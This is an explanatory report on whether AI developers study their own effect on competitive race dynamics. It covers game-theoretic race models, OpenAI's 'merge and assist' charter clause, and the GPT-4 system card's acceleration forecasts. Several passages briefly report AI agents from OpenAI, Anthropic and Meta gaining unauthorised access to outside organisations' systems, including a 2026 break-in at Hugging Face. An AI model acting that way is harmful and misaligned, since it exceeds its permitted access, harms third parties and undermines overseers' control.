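# Whether AI developers study their own contribution to race dynamics and acceleration

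## What it would mean for a company to study its part in the race

Race dynamics in artificial intelligence are the ways competitors push one another to go faster, or take less care, than each would choose alone. The competitors here are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which brought chatbots to a mass audience in November 2022. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, grew out of DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014. Meta and xAI are the other large American developers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the best-known Chinese ones. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at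 most economically valuable work.

Leaders of these companies often say that competition makes AI more dangerous. A developer that fears losing has a reason to test less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably shorten the time left to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and would pull resources away from safety research. But each company that gives this warning is also competing. When OpenAI releases a model, it adds to the pressure on Anthropic, and vice versa. A company could study how much faster, or how much less careful, its rivals became because of what it did. If little such work is public, companies may not be doing it, or they may be keeping it private.

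"Acceleration" can refer to two different effects, and the field has no settled terms for them. In this report, internal acceleration is the extra speed that a company's AI systems give to its own research. Its extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Competitive acceleration is the extra speed that one company's conduct causes in its rivals. Companies now publish measurements of internal acceleration, which they can make from their own logs. Competitive acceleration happens inside other firms, which have no reason to share their data. A developer can therefore publish a great deal about "acceleration" without studying its own effect on the race.

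### How one company speeds up another

A release shows a rival that something works, which spares the rival the risk of spending a year on a dead end. It also shows that people want the product, which may threaten whatever the rival already sells. ChatGPT showed Google both. Google declared a "code red" over the chatbot, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that it could threaten the future of Search (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Three years later, in November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, and within about two weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also declared a code red, moving resources to ChatGPT and delaying other work, including advertising.

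Pichai said in 2025 that when ChatGPT came out, Google's chatbot still had many issues and wasn't yet good enough for people to accept it from Google. Goldman notes that some of these problems persisted in products Google released, including a search feature that told users to eat glue and rocks. This is consistent with the idea that a rival's release leads a company to lower its standards for its own products, though a company can also release a bad product without pressure from a rival.

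A company's fundraising can also affect the race. Frontier training needs chips, data centres and electricity, and a company that raises more money can buy more of all three, so rivals that want to keep up must raise comparable sums. In late 2025, Goldman reports, OpenAI was counting on raising an additional $100 billion while it burned through cash, and needed growing subscription revenue to satisfy investors. Raising that much makes it harder for a company to slow down, because doing so would undercut the growth it promised. The effect on rivals is less clear. A huge round may persuade investors that the whole sector deserves their money, which speeds everyone up, but it may also use up chips and capital that rivals wanted, which slows them down. A company studying its own effect would first have to find out whether its fundraising speeds rivals up or slows them down.

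Methods also spread from one company to another. Google researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind nearly every modern large language model, and published it in a paper that anyone, including OpenAI, could read. Researchers take know-how with them when they change jobs. By Goldman's account, dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had gone to Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines by the end of 2025. Rivals can also learn from a released model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

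### What the race models predict

Economists and philosophers have tried to model how such pressures add up. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions reduce performance, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

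Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe and successful AI no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. The weaker team can score at most 0.6, by dropping all its precautions. The stronger team therefore wins with a safety level of 0.3, the highest it can choose without falling behind, since 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

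With half the enmity, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, for a score of 0.3. The laggard could still overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but that would give it only a 0.3 chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, there is a 0.6 chance that its rival succeeds, which it values at 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3, so the laggard has nothing to gain from overtaking. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

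The capability gap between the teams matters as much as the enmity. In the earlier example with enmity 1, raising the laggard's capability from 0.6 to 0.8 leaves the leader room for a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. The laggard makes the outcome worse just by getting closer, even though in this example it never wins or builds anything dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Trimming safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Trimming also adds a risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* equal teams. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level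 of one half and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose one fifth and run an 80% risk. The risk rises because each of the five teams is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster by trimming safety, but gains as much from trimming as before.

Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster at enmity 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 1 |
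|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 33% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk here, and so does giving them more information. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners that it would otherwise lack. But when teams know only their own strength, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom comes first in a large field.

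The result on information would be awkward for companies that announce every benchmark score, but it depends on the assumption that the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge except where small leads decide the race, since rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that can continuously adjust their speed will settle into pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build a lead in private before its rival can respond. Frontier developers watch one another and choose again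 every few weeks, so the later models probably describe them better on this point than the 2013 model does.

Teams in the Oxford model choose only how careful to be, and the model leaves out how soon AGI arrives. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an academic paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, which makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A chief executive can therefore believe that the race is a bad bet for everyone and still join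 it without contradiction.

In the Chicago model, extra resources per firm always speed up arrival, but their effect on danger reverses at that same market size. With few enough firms, more money can make the outcome safer because each firm can pay for safety as well as speed. This complicates the claim that fundraising makes the race more dangerous.

The most useful result for a company studying its own influence is that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A company could therefore study whether its restraint slows competitors, as well as whether its speed makes them go faster.

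*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs that each put half their computing power into capability research. They get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If one lab nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut their share of computing power for it from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule held all three labs to the same near-stop, the chance would fall to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

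Gan finds that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what a lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is small. The main example is exactly at the boundary between these cases, so a little restraint by one lab doesn't change its rivals' pace. Gan takes the inputs from an illustrative scenario rather than estimating them from data, so the 27% is not a forecast. But the paper does show that "our restraint would slow the others" and "our restraint would achieve little" can both be true in one model.

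Gan also finds, surprisingly, that if every lab published every capability finding at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. One lab publishing alone doesn't have this effect. Google's transformer paper gave rivals a method but didn't change the reward for coming first.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave the way these models assume. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a Safe move, which advanced them one step, and an Unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half but carried a growing risk of a setback if they won or tied. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. But across 2,888 decisions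 by 338 people, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the round before. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, though that pattern was less robust. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered tests found no significant effects, and volunteers in a short game may behave differently from companies. Still, the experiment offers some direct evidence that a rival's conduct can influence people more than the danger itself does.

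### Why the effect is hard to measure

The counterfactual effect of a company's action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the company acted otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it, and the estimate quickly becomes uncertain.

OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman declared a code red over Gemini 3 on December 1, 2025. Those dates alone suggest that Google made OpenAI hurry. But *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. By OpenAI's account, the company had worked on the model for many months and customers had been testing it for several weeks, which would mean that it existed before the code red. Yet Sun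 (2025) cites a report by The Verge, based on people familiar with the plans, that OpenAI had moved the launch forward from later in December.

Both accounts may be right. Gemini 3 may have moved the launch by a week or two without changing when OpenAI began the work or how capable the model was. Crediting Google with the whole of GPT-5.2 would therefore overstate its effect by many months. Relying entirely on Simo's account could miss this effect, because OpenAI had an obvious interest in not looking rattled. The clearest effect was on priorities, since Simo confirmed that more resources had gone to ChatGPT. But improving a consumer product does not necessarily accelerate frontier research.

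A company can also react more strongly to a rival's release than its actual effects warrant. According to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, the launch hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared. If Google had used the number of users it won over to estimate the pressure it put on OpenAI, the estimate would have been too low, because OpenAI was responding to the greater damage it feared.

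Better chips, public research and eager investors speed up all developers at once, which is easy to mistake for developers speeding up one another. A company that expects a rival's launch may also speed up beforehand, so the launch can have an effect before it happens. And without that launch, another firm might have set off the same reaction a little later. Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot perhaps a few months later. Chief executives rarely offer counterfactuals, but it is unclear which date he was counting from, so his remark cannot be used to measure the size of ChatGPT's effect.

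### What could serve as evidence

Rivals' launch dates are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to read too much into. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. The companies may have been competing over timing, but launches can also fall close together by chance. If two companies each launch something once a month on unrelated dates, nearly a quarter of one company's launches will fall within three and a half days of one of the other's. Dates are more persuasive when there is also evidence of a motive. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited three sources who said that Anthropic was weighing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra, soon after Anthropic's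 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown. Anonymous accounts of a plan under consideration are weaker evidence than a written decision, but they do bear on cause.

Investment after a release has the same weakness, because money was flowing into AI anyway. A better test would compare rivals' budgets and chip orders around a release that surprised them with those around a release they expected. Gemini 3 might qualify as a surprise, since Kahn mentions speculation that OpenAI hadn't expected Google's gains in pretraining, the initial stage of building a model.

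A company can avoid hindsight bias by asking forecasters in advance what rivals will do if it releases a model in March, and what they will do if it waits until September. The difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of the effect of the earlier release on rivals. OpenAI tried something of this kind before it released GPT-4. The company can later check only the forecast for the path it took, so the method can't confirm the estimate, but it does require the company to state a counterfactual.

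Internal documents are probably the best evidence, since a memo or a launch calendar can show what a company had planned before its rival moved. But OpenAI's files record its own reactions to Google, while Google holds the record of how it reacted to OpenAI. A company working alone can therefore document the pressure it feels from rivals much better than the pressure it puts on them. A full account would require several companies to share their records, or an outsider with access to all of them.

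Developers routinely publish system cards and safety frameworks. A system card comes out with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework specifies which safeguards a company requires at each level of model capability. Both deal mainly with what a model might do, and much less with how its release might affect other companies.

### Five questions for each case

No company could measure its effect on the race exactly, and it would be unfair to demand that. An honest attempt is well within reach. The same five questions apply to all nine cases, which run from OpenAI's charter of 2018 to the proposals to slow down in late 2026:

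1. Was the company's own effect on its rivals the object of study? General remarks about competition do not count, and neither do measurements of internal acceleration.
2. Was there a counterfactual? The company has to compare what it did with something else it could have done, such as a later release or none.
3. Was there an indicator, meaning something observable, such as a rival's launch date or spending, that could have shown the company to be wrong?
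4. Did the company publish its method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat or criticise the work?
5. Did a decision change? A company may study its influence with great care and then carry on exactly as planned.

The answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others. Altman's code-red memo changed decisions within days, but it concerned Google's effect on OpenAI, so the answer to the first question is no. Pichai's remark contains a counterfactual but nothing else on the list.

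## OpenAI's charter promise to assist a rival

In April 2018, OpenAI published a short charter explaining how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In the charter, OpenAI promises to drop out of the race under certain conditions. This promise is known as the stop-and-assist clause or, more often, "merge and assist".

OpenAI wrote in its charter that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do," OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

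This is a lot to promise, because OpenAI would give up its own attempt even if the rival had a 49% chance of not building AGI within two years. But the wording leaves OpenAI plenty of discretion. The charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it describes the two-year condition only as a "typical" one that "might" apply, so OpenAI isn't committed to any number.

What counts as success is also unclear. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within two years, and OpenAI and three rivals are equally likely to build it first. If success means building it first, each rival has a 25% chance and OpenAI can keep competing, even though this is the kind of late race it feared. If success includes building AGI after someone else has, all three rivals might have more than a 50% chance, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help.

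"Before we do" is ambiguous too. OpenAI may have promised to step aside for any suitable rival that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI has built it, or only for one that comes close before OpenAI is close itself. On the second reading, two companies that are level would never trigger the clause. That would be an unfortunate gap, because in the 2013 Oxford model the leading team takes the least care when the contest is close.

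### Leading now, yielding later

Just after the clause, OpenAI states that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact, because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. A company could hold both positions by leading for years and then stepping aside. But the further ahead OpenAI stays, the less likely any rival is to get close to AGI first, so a company that keeps its lead may never have to step aside.

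A leading developer also affects its rivals long before the late stage. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), by Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, described the effects of releasing the language model GPT-3 and the OpenAI API, which gave outside developers access to the company's models. Hilton wrote that the release had significantly increased the focus on large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around them. He didn't think OpenAI had predicted this, and thought doing so would have been challenging but not impossible. The clause does nothing about this kind of competitive acceleration. If safety research needs many years, a race can use up most of that time before any developer is two years from AGI.

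Hilton also listed the idea that OpenAI was unaware of race dynamics as a misconception, and quoted the clause in reply. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI was aware of them, but it concerns what OpenAI should do about a rival's progress and doesn't show how much OpenAI contributed to that progress.

The promise could still make a race safer if OpenAI never acts on it. In the Oxford model, a company that would sincerely help a careful rival win has very little enmity. In the earlier example, where the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the laggard 0.6, a laggard with an enmity of 0 instead of 1 gains nothing by skipping precautions to overtake. The leader can then take every precaution, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to zero. But this only works if the leader believes the laggard, and a rival that can't tell what would trigger OpenAI's promise has little reason to rely on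 it.

### Who decides, and what helping means

OpenAI does not appear to have said who would judge whether a rival had met the conditions. The natural candidate is the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors, but its members have conflicting interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's governance, nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The Foundation also has a financial stake in the company, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, valued at close to $200 billion. Much of that value could disappear if OpenAI stopped competing.

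Whoever decided whether the promise applied would need more than public information. Benchmark scores and system cards describe models that already exist, while a rival's odds of success over the next two years depend on what it is training now, how many chips it has on order and whether its research is going well. OpenAI can't see any of this unless the rival shares it. A rival might exaggerate its progress to get help, or hide it for fear of a takeover.

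A rival's safety is no easier to judge from outside. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Not For Private Gain point out, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A company that can miss an attack by its own models will struggle to judge whether another company's models are safe.

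The clause also leaves unclear what OpenAI would do. To "stop competing" might mean ending frontier training while continuing to sell ChatGPT, or it might mean withdrawing ChatGPT as well. To "assist" might mean sharing safety research, lending staff or handing over computing power. Tech Brew describes the clause as requiring OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival, and the nickname "merge and assist" suggests a merger, but the clause mentions neither. Such a deal between competitors could also raise antitrust issues.

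OpenAI's ability to merge with another company became an issue in 2019, when it was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. A New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026), describes the dispute. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the charter's promise to assist a rival. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman at first denied that the provision existed, according to the article, and told the magazine he didn't remember the exchange.

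Amodei now competes with OpenAI and has reasons to remember it unkindly, and the 80% figure looks too high. Even with the veto in place, OpenAI could stop training frontier models or give its research away. But little more than a year after OpenAI made the promise, Microsoft could block the most complete form of assistance.

### Trying the test on Anthropic

Anthropic is the obvious rival to apply the test to, since on paper its values are close to OpenAI's. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the two companies' commitments. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's charter describes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. But Google DeepMind has a similar mission, so mission statements alone rule out few rivals.

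Anthropic's actions are better evidence. In April 2026, according to Mowshowitz, it partnered with top cybersecurity companies to try to fix thousands of previously unknown software flaws that its Claude Mythos model had found. Amodei later called for an industry-wide slowdown. The partnership is also evidence of the model's capability, since finding flaws on that scale is work that skilled people are paid to do.

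Altman suggested that AGI was close when he wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started." Farrow and Marantz write that this was arguably the moment when, under the charter, OpenAI might stop competing and start working with others. By November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing limits on superintelligence, which also suggests that they did not think AGI was remote.

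OpenAI has good replies. It defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and finding software flaws is a small part of that work. In his remark about a takeoff, Altman was talking about AI in general and gave no odds for any particular company. OpenAI also wasn't clearly behind. Not For Private Gain reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had classed its own forthcoming model, Astra, as having critical capabilities in cyber operations. After Astra came out, sources told The Straits Times that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic's safety record has blemishes too. Its models, like Meta's, have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after running in an environment that failed to isolate them.

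Anthropic probably counts as value-aligned and safety-conscious compared with other frontier developers, though it might not meet the standard AGI requires. It is much harder to show that Anthropic was close to AGI before OpenAI was. None of these statements gives a probability of success within two years, and the companies look too evenly matched to satisfy the narrower reading of "before we do". If OpenAI accepts the broader reading, its best defence is that Anthropic's chance of success within two years is still below 50%, which it would need an estimate to support.

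OpenAI appears never to have published such an estimate, for Anthropic or any other rival, or a plan for making one. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called on the company to disclose how it would apply the clause. Ten months later the coalition asked again, this time for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to confirm the commitment and describe any preparations. OpenAI may have made an assessment in private, but the public record contains only a partial indicator, a rival's two-year odds, which OpenAI could be wrong about. There is no published method, and no known decision that changed because of the clause.

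### What is legally binding

The charter used to carry some legal weight. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm put the company's duty to its mission and the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Hilton quotes similar language from paperwork that all investors signed. An investor who lost money because OpenAI helped a rival instead of competing would have had weak grounds for complaint. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the charter's clause on assisting a rival, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives.

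In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, and removed the cap on returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for concessions. Under one of these, set out in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the new corporation must publish the charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain quotes a Financial Times report in which a lawyer in the Delaware office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

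The memorandum has legal force. The superior court in San Francisco resolves disputes over it, and neither party can end it without the other's written consent. But it requires OpenAI to publish the promise, which is much weaker than requiring OpenAI to keep it. Not For Private Gain argues that the clause would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

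The memorandum doesn't settle whether OpenAI must leave the OpenAI Charter as it is. The nonprofit has to give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change to the mission in the corporation's "Delaware charter", but that is the certificate of incorporation, a different document. If OpenAI deleted the clause from the OpenAI Charter, the state could argue that it had accepted the 2025 text as a concession and that OpenAI had broken the deal. OpenAI could reply that it had agreed to publish its principles, not to keep them unchanged.

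The memorandum may support the promise indirectly. On safety and security issues, it requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If racing a careful rival in the last two years before AGI is a safety issue, the directors couldn't refuse to stop merely because investors would lose money. They could still conclude that winning would serve the mission better. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security".

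### Did OpenAI drop the promise in 2026?

Six months after the restructuring, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist clause is not among them, and Altman does not mention the charter. In the closest passage, he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." This is broader than the clause in one respect, since no rival has to be ahead, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

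The next day, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman's post did not withdraw the promise, and the charter page still carried it in August 2026, in the same words that Hilton had quoted four years earlier. As Willison (2026) noted, a different AGI clause, under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived, appeared to lapse that week, on April 27. This may have added to the confusion.

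The omission still matters because, in its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. The company has two sets of principles on its website, and only the older one includes a promise to help a rival. In the April post, Altman had pledged that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change." OpenAI could easily confirm that the clause still applies, if it does. If the company has given up the clause, it has broken Altman's pledge.

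OpenAI's recent writing suggests a reason for letting the promise fade. In 2018 the company worried that competition would leave too little time for safety. Altman worries more that a handful of companies will control superintelligence, and Euronews quotes his comparison of AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold. By November 2026, OpenAI was arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If one leading developer stopped competing and gave its resources to another, that would leave a single, more dominant developer. This is a serious objection to the clause, and OpenAI could have made it openly when it wrote its new principles.

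### A costly promise or an empty one

Some of the people closest to OpenAI have taken the promise seriously. Amodei put it first among his demands, and state officials bargained to keep the charter in force. The promise also fits how Brockman once described the company's true mission, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI may have made a costly promise in good faith and not yet faced a rival that met the conditions.

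But OpenAI chooses the judge, interprets the conditions and decides how much help to give, so it could turn down almost any rival without clearly breaking its word. That makes the clause too vague to bind anyone who doesn't already want to keep it, and the record since 2018 supports this more sceptical view. OpenAI has had eight years to make the promise more precise, and could have done so without disclosing any secrets. It could have said who decides and what evidence they would consider, then had them review the leading rivals once a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) asked AI labs to adopt merge-and-assist clauses "and take them seriously", and an annual review would be an easy way to start.

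OpenAI could also use a trigger that doesn't depend on guessing a rival's odds of success, such as whether it is shortening its own safety tests because a competitor is about to launch. OpenAI wrote the clause in 2018 because it feared that a late race might leave too little time for precautions, and shortening tests to keep up with a competitor would show that such a race had begun.

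## OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's effect on rivals

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked outside forecasters how the launch might affect the race between AI developers, which had already begun. Its charter had dealt with a race that might come shortly before AGI. Since 2019, OpenAI had worked on release timing and on competition between developers as separate problems.

### Two precedents from 2019

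In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and other harmful text. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the strategy came from OpenAI's policy team, whose director, Jack Clark, made the public case for it. Dario Amodei led the researchers who built the model. Both men later co-founded Anthropic.

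In the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI treated the timing of a launch as something a developer could adjust for safety reasons and reconsider as evidence came in. But it mainly watched how the public used the model, not how other developers responded to it. Withholding the model also attracted publicity, because a model considered too dangerous to publish was newsworthy.

In July 2019, OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. Testing a system and studying its likely social effects take time and money, and a responsible company must also be willing to delay a product or abandon it. Racing makes each month of delay more harmful to the company. If one company cuts its testing to go faster, its expected place in the race improves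 and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut their testing too. The companies may then finish in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous products.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two evenly matched companies are competing for a prize worth 10. If both test thoroughly, each has a half chance of winning, worth 5. If only one tests, the other is certain to win, but accidents reduce its prize to 8. If neither tests, each has a half chance of 8, worth 4. Each company therefore does better by skipping tests, getting 8 instead of 5 if its rival tests and 4 instead of nothing if its rival doesn't. Both skip and get 4 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had tested.

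Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also want to be first to market, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure make drug companies pay more of the cost of unsafe products. In the example, suppose penalties cut the prize for a company that skips testing from 8 to 4. A company that expects its rival to test will now test too, because testing is worth 5 and skipping is worth only 4. But a company that expects its rival to skip testing will still skip it, because a half chance of 4 is better than the nothing it would get by testing. Even large penalties may therefore not be enough if the companies don't trust each other.

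Askell and colleagues thought five conditions would help companies cooperate on safety: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses if everyone stops cooperating, little to lose from being the only one to cooperate, and little to gain from being the only one to cheat. They recommended four steps that don't require companies to stop competing on capabilities: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on research and engineering problems, opening up development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet ethical and safety standards.

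The argument depends on coming first being a real advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that it might not be, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they described their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, have since modelled both possibilities. An advantage to going first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments instead of experimenting themselves.

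Askell and colleagues wrote about AI companies in general and did not ask how much pressure their own employer, OpenAI, was putting on the others. Researchers could use their account to check whether rivals cut back on testing after OpenAI makes a move.

### What OpenAI asked the forecasters

The *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published with GPT-4, has a short section called "Acceleration" about OpenAI's own effect. OpenAI wrote that it was particularly concerned that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up AI progress, and it called these dangers "acceleration risk". The term is broader than competitive acceleration because it includes rivals becoming less careful as well as faster. A footnote quotes the stop-and-assist clause from OpenAI's charter.

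OpenAI recruited forecasters to help it understand the acceleration risk from GPT-4 in particular. It called them "expert" because they had good numerical records in competitive forecasting, though they did not necessarily know much about AI. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as when OpenAI released GPT-4, how it publicised the model and how it made money from it, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk.

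OpenAI didn't publish the questions, but it might, for example, have asked forecasters how likely Google was to release a comparable model by the end of 2023 if GPT-4 came out in March, and how likely if it came out in September. If the answers were 60% and 45%, the forecasters would be estimating that the earlier launch raised the chance by 15 percentage points.

The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI said it had also learned from recent launches that quiet publicity could have limited effect, especially when a product made new capabilities easy to use. It reported no forecast of how the way it charged for the model would affect acceleration.

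OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability. It concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competing products in other countries. It identified many background conditions that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, existing export control agreements and scientists sharing unwritten know-how. Including export controls is surprising, since governments usually intend them to slow other countries down. They can also give a country a reason to build its own technology, but OpenAI didn't say whether it meant this.

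OpenAI acknowledged at the end of the section that its approach to forecasting acceleration was "still experimental" and that it was working on more reliable estimates. It credited Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker with the forecasting work.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not publish the probabilities, list the indicators or say how many forecasters took part. It also did not say when they made their forecasts, what they knew about GPT-4 or how much they disagreed. OpenAI gave much more detail elsewhere in the card, reporting, for example, that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that more than 50 outside experts had helped examine the model's risks.

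The main finding, that a delay "reduces acceleration", is hard to use without numbers because it would be true of very different outcomes. Suppose OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 by six months. If that had delayed the nearest rival's comparable model by five months, OpenAI would have lost only one month of its lead, and the world would have gained five months to prepare. If the rival's model had slipped by just two weeks, OpenAI would have lost most of its lead, and the world would have gained only two weeks.

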